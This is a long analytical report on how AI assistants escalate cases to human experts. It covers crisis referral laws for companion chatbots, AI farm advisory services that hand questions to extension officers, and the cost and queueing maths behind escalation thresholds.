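OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional further step in which an adult user names one other adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish in under an hour. If they agree the concern is serious, the contact gets a short message. Parents can get similar alerts about a teenager's linked account.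 The reviewers' task is to decide whether to send an alert, so the process falls well short of a warm transfer to a counsellor.

US state laws now require some form of referral. California's SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service. The law bars a companion chatbot from engaging with users unless its operator has a protocol to keep it from producing suicide or self-harm content. The protocol must include a notice that refers users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Operators must publish details of the protocol, and people harmed by a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

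An automatic message with a hotline number satisfies the referral part of SB 243. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many of these notices they issued, but not how many users called or how many reached a person. An operator whose chatbot showed the notice whenever a user expressed sadness would therefore report a high count and appear diligent.

Twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws by September 2026, and all twelve require chatbots to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to help (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). Nine of the laws take effect in 2027. Washington's will accept "automated or human-mediated responses" (quoted by the law firm Mayer Brown, 2026). Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require escalation procedures for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis.

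Under a California bill, AB 1988, a chatbot would show a warning and the 988 contact details the first time a user credibly expressed an intent or desire to harm themselves or someone else. If the user did so again within 72 hours, the chatbot would have to stop replying until a human moderator had reviewed the conversation (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026). The bill had reached the state Senate by May 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1988* (2026).

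### How early to refer

People often don't know that they are in danger, which is a good reason for an assistant to refer them early, without waiting for them to sound worried. A PROMPTS agent told Alramamneh about a woman, seven months pregnant, who had been losing a lot of blood for three days and thought it was normal.

Supporters of AB 1988 also point to deaths. The committee lists cases, many from lawsuits, in which people discussed suicidal thoughts with a chatbot, sometimes for months, and later died. These cases can't show how often this happens or whether an earlier referral would have helped, but they undermine the assumption that continuing to talk is harmless. The committee also cites researchers who argue that chatbots can reinforce vulnerable users' beliefs and cut those users off from people who might correct them.

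But there is evidence that conversation helps people who aren't in immediate danger. A call to one American warmline cost about $10, versus an estimated $100 for a 911 call, according to KFF Health News' *‘Warm’ Hotlines Deliver Help Before Mental Health Crisis Heats Up*. The warmline also reported fewer crisis calls and psychiatric hospital stays. These are its own estimates, and its callers talked to people rather than chatbots. Still, research quoted by the committee found that many users value companion chatbots because they don't fear being judged. Someone who finally mentions a dark thought and gets only a hotline number may well not mention it again.

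Early referral also requires enough people to answer the calls. The committee cites OpenAI data suggesting that about 560,000 ChatGPT users a week may show signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania. That is more than the calls 988 received in all of September 2025. Many of those users live outside the United States, and their symptoms are not the same as suicidal thoughts. Even so, sending a large share of them to helplines could make the most urgent callers wait longer.

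Much of the dispute goes away if the assistant can refer someone to a helpline and keep talking with them. Showing a helpline number is a small imposition on the user, so it needs less justification than stopping the conversation or alerting someone else.

The remaining disagreement is about whether the conversation itself is doing harm. Pausing it may protect a user whose delusion the chatbot is feeding, but leaves someone who is unwilling to talk to anyone else late at night alone with a hotline number. None of this evidence compares a pause with continued conversation among similar users, so neither side has shown which is safer.

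The speed of review would matter a great deal. The committee's summary of AB 1988 mentions no deadline or clinical training for the moderator, only that the moderator must work for the operator or act as its agent. Even at the pace OpenAI aims for with its alerts, the chatbot could stay silent for most of an hour. A service that plans to stop conversations should first make sure a trained person can join within minutes.

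### When the user refuses help

Some people won't take a referral even when it comes early. About 15% of flagged mothers don't go to hospital, according to Jacaranda's figures. The head of maternity at one Kenyan hospital told Alramamneh that some women stay away out of fear, including fear that going could bring bad luck to the pregnancy. Money may stop others, since only about 28% of the women in the PROMPTS trial could easily find 2,000 shillings if someone in their household needed treatment. Repeating the referral would do little good, so the assistant should ask these women what is stopping them.

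GamCare's *How transfers work* recommends that partners record every offer of a warm transfer, whether the caller accepted, the reason for any refusal and what staff could have done differently. An assistant could log the same details with little extra work. If many users refused because they couldn't speak aloud at home, for instance, the service could offer a text line first.

If a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a chatbot has given them crisis resources, Oregon's law requires the operator to provide "additional intervention" based on clinical best practice. Repeating the same number would hardly meet that requirement. The assistant could suggest another kind of help, such as a text line or a call to a friend, and continue the conversation with the number still on the screen. When someone's life is in immediate danger, their refusal of help shouldn't rule out intervention.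 In the December 2017 case, emergency services located the texter within an hour.

### Consent and privacy when someone else gets an alert

Users of Trusted Contact give consent in advance, when they are presumably calm enough to choose. The user picks the person, the person agrees, and either can end the arrangement later. A contact who receives an alert learns only that self-harm came up in a worrying way, and sees no quotes or transcript. ChatGPT also warns the user that an alert may follow, so they can reach out to the contact first.

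The main weakness is that the feature doesn't help people who never switch it on or who have nobody to name as a contact. The warning could also make some users say less. The contact gets only a vague message and has to judge how urgent it is without knowing what the user wrote.

AB 1988 is looser, in that an operator's policy could include notifying "any appropriate contacts or authorities", and the committee's summary doesn't make this depend on the user's consent. Such a policy would cover people who never chose a contact, but it could send the police to someone describing an old memory, or alert a relative who is contributing to the user's distress. A service that allows these alerts should tell users before their first conversation and have a trained person approve each alert.

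Users also face risks when the expert works inside the service. The PROMPTS agents who answer texts can't see mothers' names or contact details. If a mother complains that clinic staff treated her badly, Jacaranda reports the complaint to the county only with her consent.

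## How agricultural advice reaches an extension officer

At farm call centres, a generalist answers the phone and passes the questions they can't answer to specialists elsewhere. An AI assistant that escalates to extension officers takes the generalist's role, so the history of these call centres is a good guide to what can go wrong.

### India's Kisan Call Centres

The Indian government opened its Kisan Call Centres (*kisan* means farmer) in 2004. A farmer dials a toll-free number and reaches an adviser with a degree in agriculture or a related subject. According to *Features of KCC*, on the government's farm advice portal mKisan, the lines are open from 6 am to 10 pm every day, and an adviser who can't answer a question brings in a subject specialist by conference call. The agricultural university JNKVV explains in *Kisan Call Centre* that the specialist also receives the farmer's details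 and question. In the original design, if the specialist couldn't answer either, the question went to senior officials, who replied later by post or sent an extension worker.

On paper, this is a warm transfer with case notes attached, but such transfers seem to have been rare. *Decision-Oriented Information Systems for Farmers* (Gandhi and Johnson, 2017), a study for the agriculture ministry, examined five of the centres and the national call records. Nationally, the centres took more than 6.1 million live calls in the year to March 2017, or over 16,000 a day. An official flow chart shows 98% of calls at the first level and 2% at the second. If that split held that year, specialists took about 330 calls a day from the whole country.

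A low share can be reasonable, since farmers called most often about the weather and a specialist isn't needed to read out a forecast. But the 458 callers in the survey reported that 9.7% of their calls got no proper answer, about five times the share that officially went to a specialist. An agronomist couldn't have helped with all of these, because callers were least satisfied with answers about market prices and government schemes. Even so, the 98% figure probably includes many calls that should have been escalated.

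The supervisors of the five centres rated how often their advisers passed questions to specialists. Three answered "never", one "rarely", and only Gujarat's answered "frequently". These ratings aren't fully reliable, since Gujarat's supervisor contradicted that answer elsewhere in the survey by disagreeing that advisers often escalate questions. But the 140 advisers surveyed gave a similar account. They said specialists were slow to take calls and often handled them poorly, and that senior officials frequently didn't respond at all. More than 90% of the advisers relied on their own knowledge, and more than 60% searched the internet.

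The specialists mostly worked for universities and government departments, and they took farmers' calls on top of their other duties. Business Standard's *How Kisan Call Centres work* describes an office in Delhi where three second-level experts shut down their server from one to two every afternoon so that the phone wouldn't ring during lunch. The article covers one visit to one office, but it shows how easily a whole tier of experts can become unreachable without the farmer or the first adviser knowing why.

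A redesign in 2011 moved the second level closer to farmers. It required at least one expert for each specialty in every block, a subdivision of a district (Maruthi 2024, *Decision-Oriented Information Systems for Farmers*, a companion study of the state of Karnataka). Under mKisan's *Implementation of Escalation Process*, state officers had to create accounts for district officers in each of four sectors, such as horticulture and fisheries. Local experts know the soil and the season better than someone in the capital. But the plan depended on thousands of posts staying filled and officials checking their accounts, and when either failed, no one was there to answer the question.

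Gandhi and Johnson concluded six years later that escalation wasn't working in most centres. They recommended a unit of experts in each centre to build and update a database for the advisers. An AI service also has to decide whether to employ its own experts or borrow officers. Borrowed officers cost less, but they have farms to visit and no particular reason to prioritise questions from people they don't know.

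The Kisan Call Centres are still running, now at 17 locations, and callers can share photos and videos, according to the Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers Welfare's *Kisan Call Centres in Tamil Nadu* (2025). The statement doesn't give the share of calls that reach a specialist, so it's unclear from this source whether escalation has improved.

### When a phone call can't settle the problem

A farmer can describe yellow leaves over the phone, but a virus, a lack of nitrogen and too much water can all turn leaves yellow. Photos help identify the cause. According to Maruthi, farmers can take damaged plants to a Common Service Centre, a local office for online public services, where staff upload photos and send the question up the same tiers as a call.

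At a plant clinic, often a stall in a market, a trained adviser examines sick plants that farmers bring in. If the cause is still unclear, the adviser sends a sample to a laboratory. The laboratory may find an infection that no photo could show, but the disease can spread through the field before the result arrives.

Other problems require authority more than knowledge. The Centre for Sustainable Agriculture's *Kisan Mitra Farmers Helpline* (2026) covers 2,393 cases from three years of an NGO helpline in four districts of Andhra Pradesh. About half of the first year's cases involved failed government payments. Helpline staff first approach officials in the subdistrict, then file a complaint with the district, and then press departments or banks on behalf of many farmers at once. At a fourth level, village meetings teach farmers how to avoid the problem next season. Staff also visit the farmer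 if a case is complex.

The helpline resolved or closed about 83% of its cases, in a median of 26 days. The yearly median fell from 30 days to 9, but the real drop may be smaller, because slow cases from the final year could still have been open when the report came out. Results also depended heavily on the department handling the case. Cases with the revenue department, which keeps land records, had a 36% resolution rate and a median of 448 days, and staff resolved none of the requests to correct a land record.

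An assistant that sends a farmer to the revenue department has therefore chosen the right office, but the referral probably won't help. The Centre for Sustainable Agriculture says these cases need legal aid. Anyone building an assistant should record the outcome of each referral by destination, and look for an alternative to any destination that leaves cases unresolved.

### AI services and their routes to a person

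Most of the AI services for farmers report how many questions they receive. Far fewer report what happens when a farmer needs a person.

| Service | Route to a person | Reported frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Farmer.Chat (2024 version) | None described, though extension agents are among its users | None |
| Five AIEP services in Kenya and Bihar | None described | None |
| Darli | The farmer asks for an agent, or the software flags or refers the case | None |
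| Pezego-HITL in Ghana | An officer reviews each newly written recommendation | 40% of cases, in a simulation |

Farmer.Chat is a chatbot from the nonprofit Digital Green that answers from a library of farming documents and videos. Singh, Wang’ombe and colleagues (2024), in *Farmer.Chat*, counted more than 15,000 users in four countries and over 300,000 questions. The chatbot answered about 75% of them. Of the rest, 66% needed information missing from the library, 11% concerned crops it didn't cover, and 23% had nothing to do with farming. Roughly 19% of all questions were therefore about farming and went unanswered. Users in Kenya asked about 225,500 questions in roughly the first year. At the same rate, about 43,000 of those would be unanswered farming questions.

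Digital Green uses these questions to decide what to add to the library. That helps farmers who ask later, but the farmer who asked first has a sick crop now and may not try again. At about 120 a day, the 43,000 questions would also be far too many to hand over without sorting. Some of the answered questions needed a person too. Automated scoring rated about 10% of the answers as poorly supported by their source documents. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so a current version should do better.

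Many Kenyan users are themselves the human experts, either extension agents or lead farmers who pass advice on to neighbours, so they consult the assistant rather than receiving cases from it. One lead farmer told Singh and colleagues that the chatbot had solved the problem of extension officers often being unavailable or not picking up the phone. Another, whose cow had lumpy skin disease, was pleased that the chatbot gave him a solution without his having to pay a vet. The advice may have been fine, but lumpy skin disease spreads between cattle, so a vet would have wanted to know about the case to protect the neighbours' herds. A user can be satisfied even when the assistant should have escalated the case.

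The AIEP services have a similar gap. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five services that the Agricultural Information Exchange Platform supported with money from the Gates Foundation. They are an app with a phone line in Bihar, a service for women farmers and extension agents, a phone service from the company Viamo, a WhatsApp chatbot in Kenya, and Farmer.Chat. Farmers can ask these services questions by voice, text or app, but the paper describes no way for a farmer to reach an officer.

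A survey of more than 800 of their users suggests why an extension officer would help. Satisfaction was high, but half of the farmers who hadn't acted on the advice said they couldn't afford the necessary products or that nobody nearby sold them. An officer who knows the local shops could suggest an alternative. A third of all the farmers surveyed found the information hard to understand. The share is probably higher among farmers in general, because 30% of those surveyed had a degree or similar qualification and those with less education reported more trouble.

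*Agronomic advisory enhanced by AI*, from the mobile industry trade association GSMA, describes three ways that the agritech company Farmerline connects users of its Darli service to a person. Farmers can ask for a helpline agent through Farmerline's phone menu. Software reads the transcripts of AI calls and flags unhappy farmers or difficult topics for an agent to follow up. The WhatsApp chatbot can also refer complex questions to the helpline.

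Darli answers at any time, but Farmerline's human agents work only from 9 am to 5 pm, so a farmer who wants to spray at dusk can't reach an agent until morning. Darli works in 27 languages, and Farmerline adopted AI partly because its agents couldn't speak some of them. Farmers who use those languages may have no agent to take over. GSMA doesn't report how often agents take over, but Farmerline claims 8.5 million interactions so far, so even a 1% rate would have meant 85,000 follow-up calls.

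India's public chatbot, Kisan e-Mitra, deals mainly with PM-Kisan, a scheme that pays farmers income support. It is not connected to the Kisan Mitra helpline. TelecomTalk's *Indian Government Deploys AI Technologies to Boost Farm Productivity and Support Farmers* reports that the chatbot was handling over 8,000 queries a day in December 2025, and that the government has since put the total at more than 9.5 million queries from 5.3 million farmers, in 11 languages. These figures don't measure how many farmers got their money. The chatbot can show a farmer that a payment has failed, but if the cause is a bank account that doesn't match the farmer's identity number, someone has to correct the record. Farmers can also call a Kisan Call Centre, though callers there were often unhappy with answers about government schemes.

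### Which questions should go to an officer

The most specific advice on which questions to hand off comes from a meeting of 20 experts in April 2025. *Asking the right questions* (Jones-Garcia, Davis and Singaraju) lists four kinds of question that an assistant should pass to a qualified adviser when the farmer's risk or uncertainty is high: outbreaks of pests or disease, pesticides and their doses, credit or legal commitments, and complex diagnoses.

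The list is sensible, but following it literally would send officers too many cases. Pests and diseases were the most frequent topic on Farmer.Chat, and plant protection was second to weather at the Kisan Call Centres. In the earlier example, an officer's 1,500 farmers ask about 70 questions per working day. If 30% of those questions concerned pests and all of them went to the officer, the officer would have about 20 cases a day on top of any other work.

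There are two ways to reduce the number of questions the officer has to answer. The assistant can pass on only the riskiest pest questions, which requires a good estimate of risk. Or the officer can answer a common question once, and the assistant can give that answer to everyone with the same problem.

### How Pezego-HITL works

Pezego-HITL ("human in the loop"), the system in the Ghanaian pilot, does the latter. Li and colleagues describe the process as follows.

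1. A farmer photographs the pest. The app identifies it, and the report also includes the crop, its growth stage and the location.
2. The system searches its store of answers that officers have already approved. If it finds a close enough match, the farmer gets that answer at once and the process ends here.
3. If there is no match, software turns the report into a search of a database of registered pesticides, and a language model drafts a recommendation from the results.
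4. An automatic check compares the draft with the rules. The product must be on Ghana's register, the dose must be safe for the crop's growth stage, and no regional ban may apply. A draft that fails goes back for rewriting.
5. An extension officer for the area reads the draft and approves or edits it, and the farmer receives the result.
6. The approved version goes into the store for future cases.

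The match in step 2 has two parts. Crop, pest and growth stage must all be the same, and a difference in any of them rules out reuse. If they agree, the system calculates a score:

score = 0.6 × location match + 0.4 × similarity of the damage descriptions

The farmer gets the stored answer if the score is at least 0.83. Location counts for more than the damage in this score. If two farms have a perfect location match, the first term is 0.6, so the descriptions need a similarity of only 0.575 to reach the threshold. Two short accounts of caterpillar damage in maize could probably be that similar even if one farmer had a few chewed leaves and the other was losing the crop. If the descriptions are identical, the location match must still be at least about 0.72.

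### What the simulation and the surveys found

Li and colleagues tested the whole process on 1,240 simulated pest reports built to resemble two cropping seasons in two regions of Ghana. No extension officer reviewed the results. The system reused a stored answer for 739 reports (59.6%) and wrote a new one for the other 501.

If each review takes five minutes, reuse on that scale would save about 62 hours of officers' time. But the 59.6% depends on how the researchers simulated the cases. A simulation with few crops and pests produces many matches. Real farmers send blurred photos, misjudge the growth stage and grow several crops together, which would lower the rate. An outbreak could raise it, since hundreds of neighbours would report the same caterpillar within a week.

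The system followed all the pesticide rules in 94% of cases, compared with 62% for the same language model on its own and 89% for a version with the database and automatic check but no stored answers. So most of the improvement came from looking up registered products and checking the draft, and neither step takes any of an officer's time. About 74 of the system's 1,240 recommendations still broke at least one rule.

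Another language model graded these results. The researchers tested this judge on the 135 recommendations that officers had reviewed in training sessions. It flagged 16 of the 19 that officers had corrected and wrongly flagged two others. That is good agreement, but these counts imply an accuracy of 96.3%, not the published 91.9%. A more serious problem is that officers didn't only correct violations of the rules. They often added a local brand name or the amount to put in one knapsack sprayer, and a draft without these details can still be legal. The 94% is therefore the share of advice that the judge found within the rules, and an officer might still have wanted to change some of it.

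In the pilot's surveys, 80% of the 30 officers agreed that the system helped them identify pests faster, 83% said that being able to edit the AI's advice was important, and 47% said they had noticed the AI making mistakes. Their estimates of how much crop loss a farmer could avoid ranged from under 5% to over 50%, so these were guesses.

Of the 36 farmers, 33 trusted the recommendations, and 34 said they trusted a report more if they knew an officer had checked it. Thirty-four also found the button for calling the officer helpful. Before the pilot, 14 had usually got pest advice on the same day, 12 had got it within one or two days, and 10 had waited longer or never got help. Both groups answered after training or demonstration sessions, when enthusiasm tends to be highest, and nobody measured harvests.

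Both groups also complained about poor mobile coverage. Officers wanted to save reports offline and send voice messages in Twi, a widely spoken Ghanaian language. Without a signal, farmers can't send reports and officers can't approve them, so a handoff in a remote area may fail before the AI does anything.

### How an approved answer can be wrong for another field

An officer approves advice for one field on one day, but the system may give it to another farmer weeks later. Even if the crop, pest and growth stage match, something else may have changed.

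When the system drafts new advice, it considers the forecast and the number of insects per plant. The prompt that Li and colleagues publish includes a case with rain due within 24 hours. But neither the weather nor the number of insects is among the conditions for reusing an answer. Suppose that during a dry week an officer approves advice to spray in the evening. The maize farmer from the start of this report, with the same caterpillar at the same growth stage, could get that answer the night before it rains. The rain may wash the pesticide off, and the farmer will have paid for it and handled it for nothing. A farmer with only a few caterpillars could also get advice to spray that an officer meant for a badly infested field.

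Raising the threshold above 0.83 wouldn't prevent this, because the score contains no information about rain. Two fields can score a perfect 1 even if they get different amounts of rain.

Doses carry a different risk. The product names and amounts that officers added in the pilot, such as 30 to 40 ml per knapsack, were their most helpful edits because they made the advice usable for the first farmer. They are also the least safe to reuse for others, because a farmer with a more concentrated product or a smaller sprayer could follow the same advice and mix a dangerously strong spray.

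Stored answers can also become outdated if the government withdraws a pesticide or insects become resistant to it. A reused answer skips drafting and checking, so a product banned in June could keep appearing in answers written in May until someone removes it. The match also relies on the app's identification of the pest. If the app mistakes one caterpillar for another, the farmer gets an answer that was checked for a different pest.

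Other differences are harder to put into a form. Collis and colleagues found it difficult to write test questions with a single correct answer, because the right advice often depends on what grew on the plot before, how much fertiliser the farmer has already used, and what the farmer can afford. An officer standing in the field would see or ask about most of this.

Reusing answers is still worthwhile, because the alternative for many farmers is a shop that sells sprays without advice. A safer version would store only the stable part of an answer, such as which type of pesticide works on a given pest. Before sending it to another farmer, the assistant would ask which product the farmer has and how large the sprayer is, look up that day's forecast, and run the rule check again. These steps take seconds and none of an officer's time. Each stored answer should have an expiry date. The service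 should also record who received it, because a mistake that one officer approved may have reached fifty farms that all need the correction.

Farmers should know what the officer checked. If the pilot's farmers trust a report more because an officer has seen it, labelling a reused answer only "officer verified" would lead them to trust it more than the officer's check justifies. "An officer approved this advice for a similar field nearby" would be accurate, and it would give the farmer a reason to mention how their own field differs.

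### Farming compared with medicine and crisis support

Handoffs in the three fields face different deadlines and different kinds of harm. The entries below describe typical cases, and each field has exceptions.

| | Telemedicine | Helplines | Extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until harm | Minutes to months | Minutes to hours for the most urgent callers | Minutes for a poisoning, days for many pests, a season for the wrong seed |
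| Can the harm be undone? | Often, but not death or lasting injury | Distress can pass, but a death is final | A lost crop can cost a year's food or income, and pesticide poisoning can kill |
| Expert | Doctor or nurse | Counsellor | Extension officer, crop specialist or vet |
| Physical visit | Often, for an examination or tests | Rarely, mainly when someone's life is in danger | Sometimes, when photos don't settle the diagnosis |
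| Can one expert answer serve many users? | For general questions, such as how to prepare for surgery | Almost never | Often, if the fields and conditions are alike |

Reusing experts' answers suits farming best because neighbouring farmers often have the same problem in the same week. Medicine can also reuse answers for general information, as CataractBot does when it adds doctors' corrections to its documents. Reuse would suit a helpline poorly because two people may send the same words while one of them is in far more danger.

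Farm services should rank waiting farmers, as helplines rank their callers. Kisan Call Centres and Pezego-HITL don't appear to sort questions by deadline, yet farming deadlines are unusually easy to find out. The assistant can ask when the farmer plans to spray. A farmer who plans to spray tonight should go ahead of one choosing seed for next season, even if the seed question came first, because the farmer choosing seed loses almost nothing by waiting.

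Farm services could also use CataractBot's rule that a question goes to a second expert if the first doesn't respond. The Kisan Call Centres' conference calls failed largely because specialists didn't answer. A backup wouldn't have fixed the shortage of specialists, but it would have kept one person's absence from making a whole tier unavailable. CataractBot's three-hour limit is too long for a farmer waiting to spray at dusk, so the limit should depend on how soon the farmer has to act.

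The three fields differ most in their physical visits. A doctor examines one patient at a time, while an officer who travels to a village can look at one field and advise everyone whose crop has the same pest. Kenyan officers already prefer to meet farmers in groups, according to the lead farmer who told Singh and colleagues about unanswered calls. If twelve farmers around one village report the same caterpillar in a week, an assistant should send the officer one case listing all twelve, so that the officer knows to visit that village first.

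## Setting the escalation threshold when expert time is limited

A service can make better use of an officer's day by grouping similar cases and answering urgent ones first, but it still has to set an escalation threshold to determine how many cases go to the experts. The right threshold depends on how much expert time a review takes, how much harm a wrong answer does, and how many cases the experts can handle.

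### The basic rule

Suppose the assistant has a probability p of answering a question correctly. If it answers, the expected cost is the chance of an error times the cost of an error. If it escalates, the cost is one review, assuming for now that the expert is always right and replies at once. Escalating is cheaper when

(1 − p) × error cost > review cost

which rearranges to

p < 1 − (review cost / error cost)

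The right-hand side is the escalation threshold. If a review costs 1 and an error costs 20, the threshold is 95%, so the assistant should escalate any question it has less than a 95% chance of answering correctly. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so they can be measured in minutes, money or any other shared unit.

Agreeing on the ratio is harder than calculating the threshold from it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) notes that the penalty for declining to decide a case is difficult to define in some applications. It can help to work backwards from a proposed threshold. A threshold of 95% implies that one wrong answer is as bad as 20 reviews. If a clinic's doctors think a missed infection is as bad as 500 reviews, the threshold for questions about possible infections should be 99.8%.

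C. K. Chow worked out this rule for pattern recognition, where a machine could "reject" an unclear case instead of classifying it. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) traces the rule to a 1957 paper by Chow, which also solved the problem for a machine that may reject only a limited share of cases. That second version suits services that know how many cases their experts can take but can't assign a cost to a review. In *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), the cost of rejecting can differ from case to case, so each case can have its own threshold.

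Chow's rule looks only at the machine's chance of being right. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel brought in the human's chance too in *Predict Responsibly* (2017), an early paper on learning to defer, which means training a system to pass on the cases that a person would handle better. If the expert has a probability q of being right about the question, the rule becomes

p < q − (review cost / error cost)

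If the costs are the same and the officer is right 90% of the time, the threshold falls from 95% to 85%. The assistant should then keep a question it has a 90% chance of getting right, because the officer would do no better and the review would take time.

### Two hundred questions and twenty slots

Suppose farmers in one district ask the assistant 200 questions a day. The assistant has a 30% risk of error on 20 of them, 10% on 60 and 2% on the other 120. How it could estimate these risks is a separate problem. If it answers everything itself, it will make 6 + 6 + 2.4 = 14.4 errors a day on average. With a review cost of 1 and an error cost of 20, the basic rule escalates all 80 questions in the first two groups, but the officer can review only 20 a day.

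| Questions the officer takes | Expected errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4 | 288 |
| The 20 riskiest | 8.4 | 188 |
| The 80 that the rule escalates | 2.4 | 128 |
| All 200 | 0 | 200 |

Even with unlimited officers, sending them every question would cost more than following the rule, because reviewing the 120 safest questions costs 120 and prevents errors that would cost only 48. With 20 slots, the best choice is the 20 riskiest questions, which would prevent 6 errors, compared with 1.4 for 20 picked at random.

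One more slot would go to a question with a 10% risk. It would prevent a tenth of an error, worth 2, and use a review that costs 1, for a net gain of 1. Economists call this gain the shadow price of capacity. Adding it to the review cost gives a threshold that fits the officer's day:

1 − (1 + 1) / 20 = 90%

At a threshold of 90%, the assistant escalates the 20 riskiest questions and keeps the other 180. Any threshold above 70% and up to 90% would select the same 20, since no questions fall in between.

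A service can also use the shadow price to decide how many officers to hire. A second officer with 20 slots would prevent two more errors a day, for a net gain of 20. A third and a fourth would each add as much, and a fifth would add nothing. A service should therefore choose its threshold and its staffing together. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (2024) treats the two as one decision. In its model, an AI filters cases before human reviewers see them, and a stricter filter saves on hiring but misses more cases.

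Better risk estimates could be worth more than extra officers. If risk estimates could identify exactly which of the assistant's answers were wrong, 20 slots would be enough to catch all 14.4 errors on an average day. Nobody can estimate risk that well. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) compares the two kinds of investment for public services and finds that prediction isn't always the most important part. In this example, 20 more slots prevent two errors a day, so better estimates that prevented three more errors with the existing slots would be the better investment if they cost the same.

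Some farmers will also request the officer on their own. If they take eight of the 20 slots, the assistant has 12 left for cases it escalates, and expected errors rise to 10.8. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) shows that the best threshold depends on whether people also request help on their own, because cases prompted by the AI can crowd out those requests. A service that sets its threshold before counting these requests will overload its officer.

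### Ranking cases by the harm an expert can prevent

The example so far treats all errors as equally bad. But a wrong planting date and a wrong pesticide dose do very different amounts of harm, and sometimes an expert can't prevent the harm at all. It is better to rank by the product of three quantities: the risk of error, the harm an error would do, and the share of that harm the expert can still prevent. The figures below are invented.

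| Question | Error risk | Harm if wrong | Share the officer can prevent | Preventable harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a plot with an incurable virus recover? | 40% | 50 | 5% | 1 |
| Which maize variety should I plant next month? | 30% | 10 | 100% | 3 |
| What dose should I spray this evening? | 10% | 60 | 100% | 6 |

Ranking the cases by preventable harm would put the dose question first and the virus last, the reverse of ranking them by uncertainty. The officer can do little for the infected plot, but a correct dose protects both the crop and the person spraying.

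Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) prove a closely related result in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*. When one agent can take only a fixed share of tasks, it should get those where its advantage over the other agent is largest. They measure the advantage in accuracy, but the same reasoning applies to harm. A question that puzzles both the assistant and the officer should therefore rank near the bottom of the list, however uncertain the assistant is.

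The risk of a rare but severe error also raises a case's priority. If the assistant has a 1% risk of missing a stroke and the harm would be 1,000, the expected harm is 10, more than any preventable harm in the table. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) makes a similar point about social media posts. Platforms often send reviewers posts with borderline average scores, but reviewing some kinds of post with clear averages would prevent more harm because those posts vary so much.

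The last factor changes with the queue. If the officer won't see the dose question until morning and the farmer sprays tonight, the preventable harm falls from 6 to 0. The question should then not take a slot, and the assistant has to handle the danger another way, perhaps by advising the farmer not to spray yet. *Optimal Targeting in Dynamic Systems* (2025) includes a simulated support desk where some users gain a lot from a human agent when the queue is short, but can be better off with immediate help from the AI once more than seven people are waiting.

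### How waiting times grow

An officer who can review 20 cases a day can't promptly answer an average of 20 cases a day. Cases arrive in bunches and some take longer than others, so time lost on a quiet morning doesn't help in a busy afternoon. The simplest model has one officer, random arrivals and random review times, and it gives

average time from escalation to reply = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

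with capacity and arrivals both counted per working day.

| Cases escalated per day | Average time to a reply | Average number of open cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 days | 1 |
| 16 | 0.25 days | 4 |
| 18 | 0.5 days | 9 |
| 19 | 1 day | 19 |
| 19.5 | 2 days | 39 |

At 20 or more questions a day, the backlog grows without limit. The earlier figure of 8.4 errors assumed exactly 20 risky questions every day. If that number varies around an average of 20, a fixed threshold of 90% will eventually leave the officer with an unmanageable backlog. Escalating only 16 of these questions a day keeps the average reply time to a quarter of a day but results in 1.2 more errors. The assistant could do this by being slightly more selective within the riskiest group, if it can tell those questions apart.

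Each extra case sent for review also delays other people's cases, and the total delay depends on how busy the officer is. If the officer normally gets 16 cases a day, an extra case adds about 1.25 days of waiting in total, including one day for other people. If the officer normally gets 19, it adds 20 days, including 19 for other people.

Small changes in the officer's speed have large effects for the same reason. If 19 cases arrive a day, a drop in capacity from 20 cases a day to 19.5 doubles the average time to a reply. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) applies this to doctors who can either confirm an AI's advice or take longer to diagnose from scratch. If worries about liability push doctors towards the slower method, waits can rise sharply in a service already near capacity.

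Mistakes can also return as new cases. Suppose the assistant escalates 16 questions a day, makes 9.6 errors on the rest, and half of those farmers come back needing the officer. The officer then faces 20.8 cases a day, and the queue never clears. To bring the total back to 16, the assistant could escalate only about 10 new questions a day. A service that counts only first escalations will therefore overestimate how many questions it can escalate. *Diagnosis and Recovery in AI Workflows with Scarce Expert Capacity* (2026) includes such later failures in its model of demand for experts.

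*SARC* (2026), a framework for controlling AI agents, defines escalation as too slow if the expected wait is longer than the time in which someone could still undo the action. The designer then has to add staff, escalate fewer cases or block the action. If no operator can respond in time, the system must refuse by default.

An assistant that gives advice can apply the same idea by declining to answer some questions. Suppose that leaving a farmer without an answer does 4 units of harm and a wrong answer does 20. Even when no officer is available, the assistant should answer only if its risk of error is below 20%. It would answer a question with a 10% risk, but at a 30% risk it should say that it doesn't know and give interim advice.

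### A threshold that falls as the backlog grows

A fixed threshold ignores the state of the queue. On a quiet day it leaves the officer idle while the assistant guesses, and on a busy day it adds cases to a queue that is already too long. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, a paper by researchers at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, work out how the threshold should move. They prove that the best rule has the same form as the basic one:

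threshold = 1 − (marginal cost of escalation / error cost)

The marginal cost of escalating a case is the cost of reviewing it plus the expected cost of the extra waiting it causes. This marginal cost never falls as the backlog grows, so the threshold never rises.

We can illustrate the effect with the officer's 200 questions by assuming that each case already waiting adds a hypothetical 0.2 to the penalty for escalating another.

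| Backlog | Marginal cost of escalation | Threshold | Questions escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 95% | Those with 30% and 10% risk |
| 5 | 2 | 90% | Those with 30% risk |
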